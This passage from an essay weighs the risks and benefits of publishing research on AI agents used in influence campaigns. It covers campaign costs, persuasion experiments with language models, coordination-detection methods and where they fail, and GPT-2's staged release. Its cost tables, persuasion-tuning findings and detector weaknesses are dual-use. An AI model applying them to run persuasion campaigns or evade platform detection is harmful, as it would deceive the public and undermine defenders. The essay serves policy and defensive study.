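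A campaign with 1,000 accounts that each post ten times a day would produce 300,000 posts in a month. Coordination is its least certain cost. In the Southern California simulation, one round with 50 agents took about an hour on data-centre hardware. If each agent acts once a round, ten such machines would give each of the 1,000 accounts twelve turns a day. Kapoor and colleagues cite a rental price of $1.80 an hour for a data-centre processor in February 2024. At that price, ten processors would cost about $13,000 for the month, or several times that if each machine needs more than one.

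| Input | Calculation | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by staff | 300,000 posts at $0.44 | $100,000 |
| Text drafted by a model and checked by staff | At best 70% less | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Text written by a model alone | 300,000 posts at $0.0006 to $0.024 | $100 to $10,000 |
| Coordination by agents | Ten processors for a month | $10,000 |
| Blank accounts | 1,000 at $0.10 to $0.26, with up to five attempts each | $100 to $1,000 |
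| Existing accounts with a million followers | $6 to $195 per thousand | $10,000 to $100,000 |

These estimates come from different years and sources, and the computing figures are probably too high for 2026. Musser noted that one of OpenAI's older models already cost a thirtieth as much as its best one. Even if the estimates are far off, a model can still reduce text from this campaign's biggest expense to one of its smallest. A state or a firm could easily afford the coordination and the accounts. An amateur probably couldn't run a thousand agents, but could run ten for far less.

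The table understates how hard it is to find an audience, because followers who came for football or recipes may ignore political posts or leave. View counts are also a poor guide to real readership, because they can be faked. According to a 2022 study cited by the University of Cambridge, about ten euros buys 90,000 fake views of a post or 200 fake comments.

The cost of real attention is unpredictable. Of two Russian networks in Meta's report, the one that used patriotic advertisements spent about 12 cents per Facebook follower, while the one behind the invented think tank spent about $16, more than a hundred times as much. What an operator gets for the money varies more for attention than for any other input in the table.

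So finding an audience is the main constraint on a campaign meant to reach many people. In their assessment of Musser's paper, Kapoor and colleagues similarly noted that distributing propaganda probably costs more than writing it. Musser had also warned that the model left out distribution. *Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper on AI in the 2024 elections, likewise lists the difficulty of reaching the intended audience as one reason people overestimated AI's effect.

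The estimate for the published simulations is lower because they mostly concern writing and coordination. A paper would add much more if it explained how to keep accounts running despite a platform's defences, or how to get strangers to pay attention. Reviewers should look for those two things first, even in a paper that never mentions propaganda.

### How well AI persuades people who are listening

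*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Across three studies, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

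Models can clearly change minds under these conditions, by about nine points on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) more than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies about seven points for the message and ten for the conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than a group of expert humans that included four world debating champions. An operator who can get someone into a long written conversation therefore no longer needs a talented human to conduct it.

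Hackenburg and colleagues' most relevant result for publication decisions is that selecting among a small open-weight model's replies made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the small model generated at least a dozen replies and the second model selected one. This raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama from about six points to nine. Training the small models to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference.

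Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that even actors with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems that bypass the safeguards on large commercial models. Their method supports this less well than it seems to, because the small model that matched GPT-4o relied heavily on a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies. They trained that version through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations with people whose opinions they had measured. An operator who wanted to avoid hosted models would need an open model to choose the replies and a similar collection of conversations.

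The gain may also be smaller for the models that operators use. The researchers had given the small Llama model only general conversational training. When they applied the same method to models that companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was 0.6 points.

Other results could save an operator money. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, so detailed voter profiles seem to be a poor investment. Telling the model to use many facts and arguments added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be persuasive. The same instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate. In one comparison, GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

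The team, which included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, made its code and replication materials public. By the criteria above, the publication gives operators tuning knowledge, code and results measured on real people. It probably contains more that an operator could use than any of the studies of simulated campaigns. But its results also correct exaggerated fears about personal targeting, so this risk doesn't mean the team should have kept it secret.

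The paper can't give an operator willing participants. The people in the experiments were paid to take part, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues say the need for willing participants may be the most important practical limit on AI persuasion, since it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long political discussion with an AI.

### What happened when a real campaign had to compete for attention

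Evidence from real campaigns is much less impressive. Schroeder and colleagues cite *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, in which Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and examined which posts had appeared in their feeds.

Posts from the Russian accounts could have reached an estimated 32 million Americans. But in the last month before the election, the average user's feed contained only about four such posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

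Exposure also had no detectable effect on political polarisation. Eady and colleagues estimated that it lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. This is compatible with no effect, but also with a very small effect in either direction, which could matter in a state as close as Wisconsin, where Trump won by 0.77 points.

The study was also observational, so people who saw many Russian posts may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. A few respondents accounted for most of the exposure, so much of the evidence about heavy exposure comes from about 15 people. The study covered only Twitter, and the accounts were run by people who posted messages, not by agents that could converse with anyone who replied.

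These findings don't contradict the persuasion experiments. A campaign whose arguments persuade careful readers can still fail if it has few such readers. AI does more to improve the arguments than to get people to read them.

DiResta's recent review also leaves the effect on public opinion open. Shapiro went further in a talk a year earlier, saying that people often overstate the impact of such campaigns and that there was little evidence of major effects or of language models amplifying propaganda.

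### Harm without persuasion

An operator may not need to change anyone's mind to do harm. If false consensus and harassment are harmful by themselves, studies of opinions and votes won't measure that harm, and an estimate that counts only persuasion as success will be too low.

The best recent evidence comes from a new study by Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, which they describe to Dean Jackson in the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They followed 11 invented stories about the wealth of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. One claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Before the story appeared, almost nobody mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together, so the researchers could count the posts that did so afterwards.

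In the week after it appeared, each story accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts on X about Zelenskyy. Linvill argues that shifting the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe.

That is a large effect on what people discussed, but it doesn't show that they agreed, since a post that mocks or debunks the Cartier story also contains the word "Cartier". The 11 stories were well documented, and researchers are more likely to document stories that spread. The campaign also reached its audience through influencers who already had followers. It is therefore good evidence that a campaign can change what people discuss without persuading them, but weak evidence that a group of AI agents with new accounts could do the same.

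Chatbots may make it easier for influence operations to reach an audience. In October 2026, a fake video linked to Russia falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. An operator who can get a false story into chatbot answers doesn't need to build a following to reach people who are looking for information. If this becomes reliable, audiences will be easier to reach, and estimates that assume they are hard to reach will need revising.

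Fear of influence campaigns can do damage too. Eady and colleagues point out that foreign campaigns may succeed through the domestic reaction they provoke, and that the study's results don't rule this out for 2016. Researchers therefore have a reason to be careful with publicity, because a press release that exaggerates what campaign agents can do might increase distrust even if no operator reads the paper.

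The size of the community also matters. The campaign controlled one account in five in the Southern California simulation and one in eleven in IO Factory. No operator could approach those proportions on X as a whole. But twenty agents could make up a fifth of a local discussion group with a hundred active members, and an amateur could afford to run them. The simulations are therefore more realistic than they first appear for a campaign that aims to make a small community believe that most of its members hold some view.

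Harassment needs even less of an audience, because only the target has to see the messages. A few dozen accounts might be enough to drive a journalist or a local councillor offline. An operator needs little more than cheap text, coordination and blank accounts, so a released tool that coordinates agents could add much more to harassment than to a campaign to win an election.

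## Estimating what a publication adds for defenders

A publication prevents harm only if a defender does something with it. The possible users are platforms, threat analysts, election bodies and other researchers, and a published experiment could help them in four main ways:

- **Labelled data.** Researchers and platforms train or test detectors on campaigns whose members they know for certain.
- **Tests of platform changes.** A platform tries a new feed rule on simulated users before trying it on real ones.
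- **Warning.** Analysts and election officials learn what to look for.
- **Evidence for policy.** Legislators and regulators use the results to decide what to require of platforms.

Researchers already use simulated campaigns as labelled data. There is much less evidence that anyone has used the other routes.

### Why researchers simulate campaigns

Researchers outside the platforms used to have more real data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. Boutopoulou was also lead author of a British taskforce's report on access to social media data. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, writes that the taskforce gathered evidence for a year and concluded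 that researchers still face significant barriers, including when they study misinformation and national security.

Platforms also used to share data on the campaigns they removed. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes work with this data at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. In October 2022, for example, Twitter shared data on six networks that it had connected to China and Iran. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes.

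The observatory has since closed. DiResta, who helped run its election work, blames political pressure. In 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, but it released very little about them. About 200 had posted on American AI and energy policy. X did not say how much attention those posts received or what the other accounts did.

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to share some data with researchers. Under Article 40, researchers who study systemic risks can ask a platform for public data or apply through a national regulator for non-public data. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, explains the procedure in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. According to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), the rule applies to about 25 services, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. Reddit became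 one of them in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). But the law never defines "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies exploit this by offering aggregated, anonymised datasets. Such data would be little use for finding coordination, which requires seeing what individual accounts did.

Researchers would still need simulation even with better access to real data, because those data rarely come with reliable labels. They mostly rely on platform takedowns to identify a campaign's accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) point out in *TeleTwin* that takedowns are incomplete and biased towards what platforms can already detect. Researchers also cannot rerun a real campaign with half as many accounts, so Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) built an artificial one in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations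 in simulated social networks*.

### How behavioural detection works

Language models have made copied text a poor sign of coordination, so detectors increasingly look for accounts that act alike. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes a common method, in which investigators connect each account to its actions and then link accounts whose actions overlap. Common actions, such as sharing a popular video, count for less because millions of unconnected people take them.

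Suppose an investigator examines 1,000 accounts in one town. Three campaign accounts pose as a nurse, a student and a retired driver, and a fourth account belongs to a real football fan. All four write in their own words, so a search for copied text finds nothing. The investigator gives an action that n accounts took the weight

weight = log₂(1,000 / n)

which is 1 for something half the accounts did and about 8 for something only four did.

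| Action | Accounts that did it | Weight | Nurse | Student | Driver | Football fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared the day's biggest news story | 500 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Re-shared an obscure page's post within an hour | 4 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replied to a councillor's announcement | 8 | 7 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The strength of a link is the total weight of the actions two accounts share. The nurse and the student score 1 + 8 + 7 = 16, and the driver scores 9 with each of them. The football fan scores 1 with everyone. The three campaign accounts therefore form a cluster even though no two of them wrote the same sentence.

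Four accounts re-shared the obscure post, and the fourth may just belong to a friend of whoever runs the page. The method links this person to the campaign almost as strongly as it links the driver. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) stresses that ordinary users often behave alike without any plan. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate an account, but it doesn't prove that the account belongs to a campaign.

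Detectors also have to allow for how much each account posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis divide the number of matching posts, c, by the size of the two accounts' output:

link = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Two newspapers that each publish 1,000 posts and match 50 times would score 0.05. Two small channels with 50 posts each and 10 matches would score 0.2. Without this correction for posting volume, the big news outlets look more suspicious than the campaign, as they did in the researchers' first tests.

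### Meta's judgement

In its August 2026 report, Meta concluded that behavioural detection still works against AI-enabled influence operations. All the networks in the report used AI, and Meta says it identified them through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. It considers these signals hard to hide completely, however convincing the content is.

This is the best evidence from inside a large platform, but Meta can count only the networks it caught. The report would look the same if Meta's methods had missed quieter ones. Meta found the network behind the invented Burke Institute only after OpenAI shared information about it. Platforms in general missed about half the fake accounts in the NATO centre's tests. Meta expects agents that plan and adapt to be a harder problem, and it describes the defenders' advantage as real but "likely not indefinite".

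Meta also has information that outsiders lack, such as where accounts log in from and which devices they use. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how well an independent researcher could do with public posts alone.

### Labelled campaigns for testing detectors

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested what outsiders can detect. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025. They then inserted campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels, with posts written by a language model, into this data. The campaigns spread only fictional claims, for example about a relief group that does not exist. Because the researchers had created the campaign channels, they could score each detector exactly.

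The study measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting did well only when the campaign left the trace they looked for. Otherwise they did little better than guessing.

A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It scored 1.00 on every campaign that posted its message often, including those that mixed English and Russian. On campaigns that posted rarely it still scored 0.87 to 0.94, but at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign, so an analyst who could check only ten would have spent most of that time on channels outside it.

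These results conflict with Meta's less than they appear to, because the Telegram detectors had access only to public messages and not to the log-in and device data that platforms hold. Together, the findings suggest that platforms can still detect influence operations and that outsiders are losing the ability to check the platforms' work.

The test also measured how often detectors wrongly flag ordinary channels. When set to find 80% of the channels in one of the quiet campaigns, the meaning-based detector wrongly flagged about 17% of ordinary channels, including 27% of those aligned with Iran but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones. A word-matching detector was more uneven. During the war, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels but only 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. Some of these groups are tiny, but a platform that acted on such results would silence some political communities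 much more than others. An estimate of defensive value should subtract that harm.

Other researchers have used published simulations in the same way. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) presents a new detector for accounts run by language models, trained and tested on two public datasets. One of them, BotSim-24, comes from a simulated botnet. The published simulation clearly contributed to later defensive research, but it is unknown whether any platform has adopted the detector.

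### Testing platform changes on simulated users

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used OASIS, the simulator that IO Factory is built on, to study how a platform could get people to engage more with reliable news (*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*). They gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real tweets at a time and tried adding two or four news posts, moving two news posts to the top, or showing two as if a celebrity had posted them.

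Every change increased engagement. The average user engaged with news 0.03 times per feed without any change, 0.23 times with two added posts and 1.62 times when those posts were at the top. The last result is probably inflated, because language models tend to favour material at certain positions in a long input, whereas people scroll and may stop anywhere. Even in unchanged feeds, 70% of all engagement went to the first three positions.

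The researchers compared one of the changes, adding news, with a field experiment in which people saw more news on YouTube. They divided the rise in news's share of engagement by the rise in its share of the feed:

- People on YouTube: 16.29 / 11.99 = 1.36
- Simulated users, two posts added: 6.55 / 4.93 = 1.33
- Simulated users, four posts added: 10.98 / 9.86 = 1.11

The match is encouraging, although the YouTube study measured watching and the simulation measured likes, comments, shares and follows. Nobody has made the same comparison for the other two changes. Li and colleagues propose simulation for choosing what to test on people, which seems the right use for it, but they do not report that a platform has tried this.

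A platform could test defences against campaign agents in the same way, by checking whether a change to the feed reduces a campaign's reach. Buitrago López and colleagues built most of what such a test needs. Their network has 1,000 accounts, of which the campaign controls between 0 and 45%. They ran each setting five times with each of three strategies: introducing a new story, amplifying a popular one, and replying to posts to undermine a story. They call this last attack "counter-narrative", though the name suggests a defence. They leave defensive measures to future work.

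To measure beliefs, they had a language model play each user and asked it five questions about the story, once before the campaign and four times during it. They did not set a formula for how beliefs change, whereas IO Factory did.

| Strategy | Share of ordinary users reached | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a story | Low and variable with few accounts, above 80% when the campaign controlled 30% | Agreement rose only with many accounts |
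| Amplify a story | Usually above 80%, even with few accounts | Small gain over a trend that was already rising |
| Undermine a story | Above 90% in four of five runs with 4% of accounts | Agreement fell instead of rising |

The team concludes that undermining a story was the most effective strategy in these tests. But each strategy had a different subject (immigration, relations between China and the West, and the war in Ukraine), so the subject may explain some of the difference. Reach is also a generous measure because it counts anyone who read even one campaign message, and the network had no moderation.

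The study's one useful finding for defenders is that reach is a poor guide to influence, since the amplifying campaign reached nearly everyone but changed little. The rest of the study compares ways to attack, so any further defensive value will depend on someone using the simulator to test a defence.

### A shared catalogue for analysts

Buitrago López and colleagues built their attacks from techniques in DISARM, a public catalogue that gives each manipulation technique a name and a number. Threat analysts use the same catalogue to describe real campaigns. An experiment described in these terms is easier for them to use, because they can look up each technique and search for it in their own data.

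That search is slow, and Tseng, Toledano and colleagues (2026) tried to automate it in *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*. Their system, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, picks a technique from the catalogue and predicts what traces it would leave. Flooding a channel with comments, for instance, should leave unusual bursts at certain hours. The system then queries the data and breaks what it finds into separate claims.

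The team ran the system on two real campaigns whose accounts people had already labelled. One was a Chinese campaign on X against the exiled businessman Guo Wengui, and the other was a Russian campaign on Telegram before Moldova's 2025 election. A claim passed if it was precise and statistically significant, and if the odds of an account fitting it were at least three times as high for campaign accounts as for other accounts.

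Only 24 of 84 claims passed. Counted by technique, 14 of 28 passed, but a technique needed just one successful claim out of as many as three. The most striking success on X was a burst of accounts created in August 2018. Of these, 97% belonged to the campaign, but so did 80% of all the accounts in that dataset.

The Moldovan result is more valuable. The system led analysts to more than 30 suspicious accounts that they had missed in their own investigation, in addition to the 584 they had confirmed. The run took about 35 minutes of computing and cost $11.40. However, the system missed accounts that repeatedly acted within minutes of each other, which is one of the most familiar signs of coordination. Tseng and colleagues present the system as an aid to human analysts, and its failure rate supports that description.

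Both tests relied on data that others had published about real campaigns. The data on the Chinese campaign came from a platform's disclosures, the kind DiResta says have largely stopped.

### Warning and evidence for policy

The Southern California team advised platforms to watch how accounts behave together. According to Ballon, it is unknown whether platforms will act on this advice. Luca Luceri noted that removing bots aggressively could shrink the user numbers that the platforms' business depends on.

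The warnings have reached some people who work on defence. Tseng and colleagues, who include researchers from Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security and Belgium's Royal Military Academy, cite Olejnik's laptop study as evidence that AI makes inauthentic content cheap to produce. This is a modest use, since the point was already widely accepted. No platform, election body or legislature appears to have announced a change because of any of these simulations. Some may have acted privately, as platforms rarely explain how they improve their detectors.

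A publication could influence policy through the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess risks to elections. A regulator could ask a platform how it would detect a campaign like the ones researchers have simulated. But weak evidence can mislead policymakers. DiResta writes that after X's announcement, politicians described 200 accounts that posted about AI and energy as 200,000 Chinese accounts manufacturing opposition to data centres. The Clemson researcher Darren Linvill reconstructed part of the network and found essentially no audience. A press release about a simulated campaign could similarly give officials a reason to dismiss real public opposition as fake.

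### Whether simulated users behave like people

Defenders can learn about an audience from a simulation only if language models respond as people do. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis" in which many researchers check only that the output looks plausible. Three recent studies compared models with people directly.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply, and were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

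Different models made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed with the real person, while GLM-4.7 accepted about a quarter, so the same simulated campaign could look effective or ineffective depending on which model judged it. The models' judgments also matched each other much more closely than they matched people's, so repeating a simulation on a second model is a weaker check than it appears.

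In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views before and after reading three Reddit comments, and had six models imitate each person. When the models were given a person's real starting view, five of the six showed no overall bias towards one side. But the models' simulated views shifted more often than people's did, and by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of which comments were convincing had almost no relation to people's. When the models had to guess the starting views from details such as age and personality, all six failed.

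The team also tested Gemma 4 31B, the model used in IO Factory, and its predictions were off by an average of 0.69 points on a five-point scale. IO Factory used Gemma for a different task, rating how persuasive posts were, so this figure isn't the margin of error for IO Factory's results. The failure to rank comments gives more reason to doubt those ratings, because ranking comments is closer to that task.

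In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the profiles of 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and then had a chance to change their own. Eleven of the models moved closer to the others' views than the people had, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. A simulation built on such models will probably exaggerate how easily a fake crowd can sway real people, so the finding matters most for assessing the fear of false consensus.

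Some evidence also supports the use of simulated populations. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that groups of agents matched human groups even though the individual agents did not behave like people. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' result on added news. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also simulated their Telegram network, and the simulated daily volume of posts about the conflict followed the real volume closely (a correlation of 0.86, against 0.64 for a simple statistical model). On the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, however, the volume roughly doubled in the simulation but grew more than tenfold in reality.

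Simulations therefore seem more reliable for broad patterns than for which people hold which beliefs. A result is more credible when someone has checked that particular effect against data from real people.

Poor validity also makes a study less useful to operators. An operator who copies the messages that worked best in a simulation may be optimising for a language model's responses rather than people's. A reviewer who dismisses a simulated audience when estimating the benefits should therefore dismiss it when estimating the risks. But the two estimates can still differ, because an unscrupulous operator can quickly test an idea on real people and a responsible researcher can't. Findings about how the agents themselves behave may still be useful to both operators and defenders.

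### Why a detector can work in a simulation and fail outside it

A detector learns what distinguishes a campaign from the ordinary activity around it, so if that activity is unrealistic, the detector can learn the wrong difference. Antonakaki and Ioannidis showed how serious this is by placing their campaigns inside the simulated Telegram network. The meaning-based detector, which had found similar campaigns perfectly in real data, scored about 0.6. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones.

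The ordinary channels were the main reason the whole network looked like a campaign. The same language model wrote for all of them, in response to the same news, and by the detector's measure they resembled one another about 40 times as much as real channels do. A detector trained on real people's posts mixed with campaign posts from one model may make the opposite error, learning to recognise that model's style and then missing a campaign that uses another. A simple program could already tell the simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

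*Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) finds that transferring a detector from one dataset to another "remains challenging", even when both datasets consist of real accounts.

The share of accounts that belong to a campaign matters too. The table below is for a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. The first row uses the proportions of IO Factory, and the second uses those of an invented but more realistic platform.

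| | Campaign accounts | Ordinary accounts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100 | 89% |
| Platform | 1,000 | 999,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |

The detector is equally accurate in both rows, but on the platform more than nine in ten of the accounts it flags are innocent. Researchers who publish a detector tested in a simulation can correct for this by reporting how it would perform with realistic proportions of malicious and innocent accounts.

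### Attackers read detection papers too

Operators can learn what to imitate from a paper that reports which campaigns a detector misses, as the Telegram study does. Some detection research is even more directly useful to them. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025) describes a detector that generalised better after training on generated bot posts, but the same process made the bots more like people.

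Operators adapt. Meta reports that the Russian actors behind Doppelganger, a long-running influence campaign, split it into smaller, more varied campaigns after years of takedowns. The operation that Tseng and colleagues studied in Moldova appears to have moved over the past year from repetitive comments to more varied, AI-written ones.

But neither case involves a research paper. Operators can see when a platform removes their accounts, and they can work out for themselves that repeating the same comment is risky. Adapting can also make a campaign less effective. Meta says constant pressure lowers the quality of Doppelganger's campaigns and reduces their reach, and an operator who posts less to avoid detection will usually reach fewer people. Meta uses GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data, to publish technical traces of the networks it removes, presumably because it thinks they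 help other defenders more than they help operators.

On the present evidence, publishing the general finding that a type of detector fails probably helps defenders more than operators, because defenders have more to learn from it. An operator who suspects that a detector is weak can test it by running a campaign, but an analyst who relies on the detector may never notice what it misses. The exact signals and thresholds that a particular platform uses would be much more useful to an operator, but outside researchers rarely have those to publish.

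## Weighing the two and choosing what to publish

Publishing research on campaign agents can help both operators and defenders, so whether to publish depends on which effect is larger. Nobody can measure either effect well, but a simple calculation shows what someone who favours publication has to believe.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that operators would run 20 equally harmful influence operations next year, and that publishing a paper enables two more. The paper also helps defenders, who can use it against all 22. If N is the number of campaigns without the paper, a is the number it adds and s is the share of harm that defenders prevent because of it, publication reduces the total harm when

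(N + a) × (1 − s) < N

which is the same as

s > a / (N + a)

Defenders therefore have to cut the harm by more than 2/22, or 9.1%. All the figures here are illustrative. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cut in harm needed |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1% |
| Operators would run 200 campaigns anyway, not 20 | 1.0% |
| The paper enables 10 campaigns, not 2 | 33.3% |
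| Each added campaign does only a tenth of the usual harm | 1.0% |
| The paper also makes the 20 existing campaigns 5% more harmful | 13.0% |
| Defenders need six months to respond | 18.2% in the remaining six |

On the attackers' side, the harm a paper adds beyond what would happen anyway matters most. If influence operations are already common, a paper that enables a couple more needs to help defenders only slightly to be worth publishing.

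The defenders' effect should be estimated in the same way, because a 9.1% cut in harm is harder to achieve than it may seem. Suppose the platforms that might use the paper host half of all the harm and could prevent 30% of what they host. If they were certain to act, total harm would fall by 15%. For the expected cut to reach 9.1%, the chance that they act because of the paper has to be at least 61%. That seems very optimistic, since no platform appears to have announced a change because of a simulated campaign.

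But two extra campaigns may be far too high an estimate, since no public report links an operator to this research either. If the paper has only a one in five chance of enabling a single campaign, a is 0.2 and the platforms need only a 7% chance of acting. So the answer depends on two small probabilities that nobody knows, and a team can get the result it wants by choosing them. The calculation is more useful for comparing two versions of a publication. A team can ask whether adding the code would raise the defenders' chance of acting by enough to outweigh the harm from the campaigns it might enable.

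### When disclosure favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what these probabilities depend on. Publishing a result gives attackers little if they can't apply it, or if they would have discovered it themselves or learned it from one another. The attackers who gain most are therefore skilled enough to use a result but not to find it, a range of skill they call the "Goldilocks zone".

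Which groups fall into this zone depends on what the researchers release. A new idea helps capable groups that had nearly reached it, while code helps weaker groups, because capable ones can write their own from the paper. A paper on campaign agents would therefore probably put influence-for-hire firms in this zone, and a working tool would probably add amateurs.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common argument for publishing, that another team will soon publish the same thing anyway. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This addresses the problem that each paper raises the baseline against which reviewers judge the next one. The rule is a good one for a conference, which can apply it to everyone, but it is less convincing for a single team, whose restraint achieves little if its competitors publish a month later.

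Defenders benefit from a publication if they didn't already know the result, if a good fix exists and if the fix spreads quickly. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and users' computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in locks. In 2003 a researcher described how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building.

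Shevlane and Dafoe think the weaknesses that AI misuse exploits are often hard to patch, like flaws in physical locks, because they are ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

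This is only partly true of influence operations. People tend to take apparent agreement as evidence, and that habit is as hard to change as trusting a familiar voice. But a campaign also needs accounts on a platform, and a platform can change its rules for all users overnight. In the NATO centre's tests, platforms became much better at removing fake accounts within a single year, which is fast for a social problem.

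Even so, a platform's fix differs a lot from a software patch. It doesn't spread to other platforms, and removal rates in the same tests differed enormously between platforms. It also harms real people whom detectors wrongly flag, and a platform may not want to reduce its own user count.

This suggests treating two kinds of finding differently. Disclosure has a fair chance of helping when a study shows that a platform fails to detect a certain pattern of account behaviour, because the platform can act on the finding. If a study shows which messages best persuade lonely people, operators can use the result at once, while defenders can do little except warn the public.

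Shevlane and Dafoe add that large technology companies are the defenders most likely to have already found a result on their own. Meta may therefore learn little from a published simulation. Independent researchers and election officials would learn more, but they can only press the company to change its platform's rules.

### What happened with GPT-2

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It released the smallest of four versions immediately, the next two in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI called this a staged release.

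*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the delay to study the risks with four outside research groups. Researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable news stories the models had written and showed them to people. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, similar to real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that its output soon expressed the ideology.

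OpenAI monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical skill, but no direct misuse of GPT-2. OpenAI thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. This monitoring would miss capable state agencies, which don't plan operations in public forums. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

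Critics objected to the delay for several reasons. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said that such models were not dangerous. When his team published its own model, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they made openness more important, since researchers need the tools to guard against misuse. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious person could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. A student in Munich also rebuilt the model but, after talking to other researchers, decided not to publish it.

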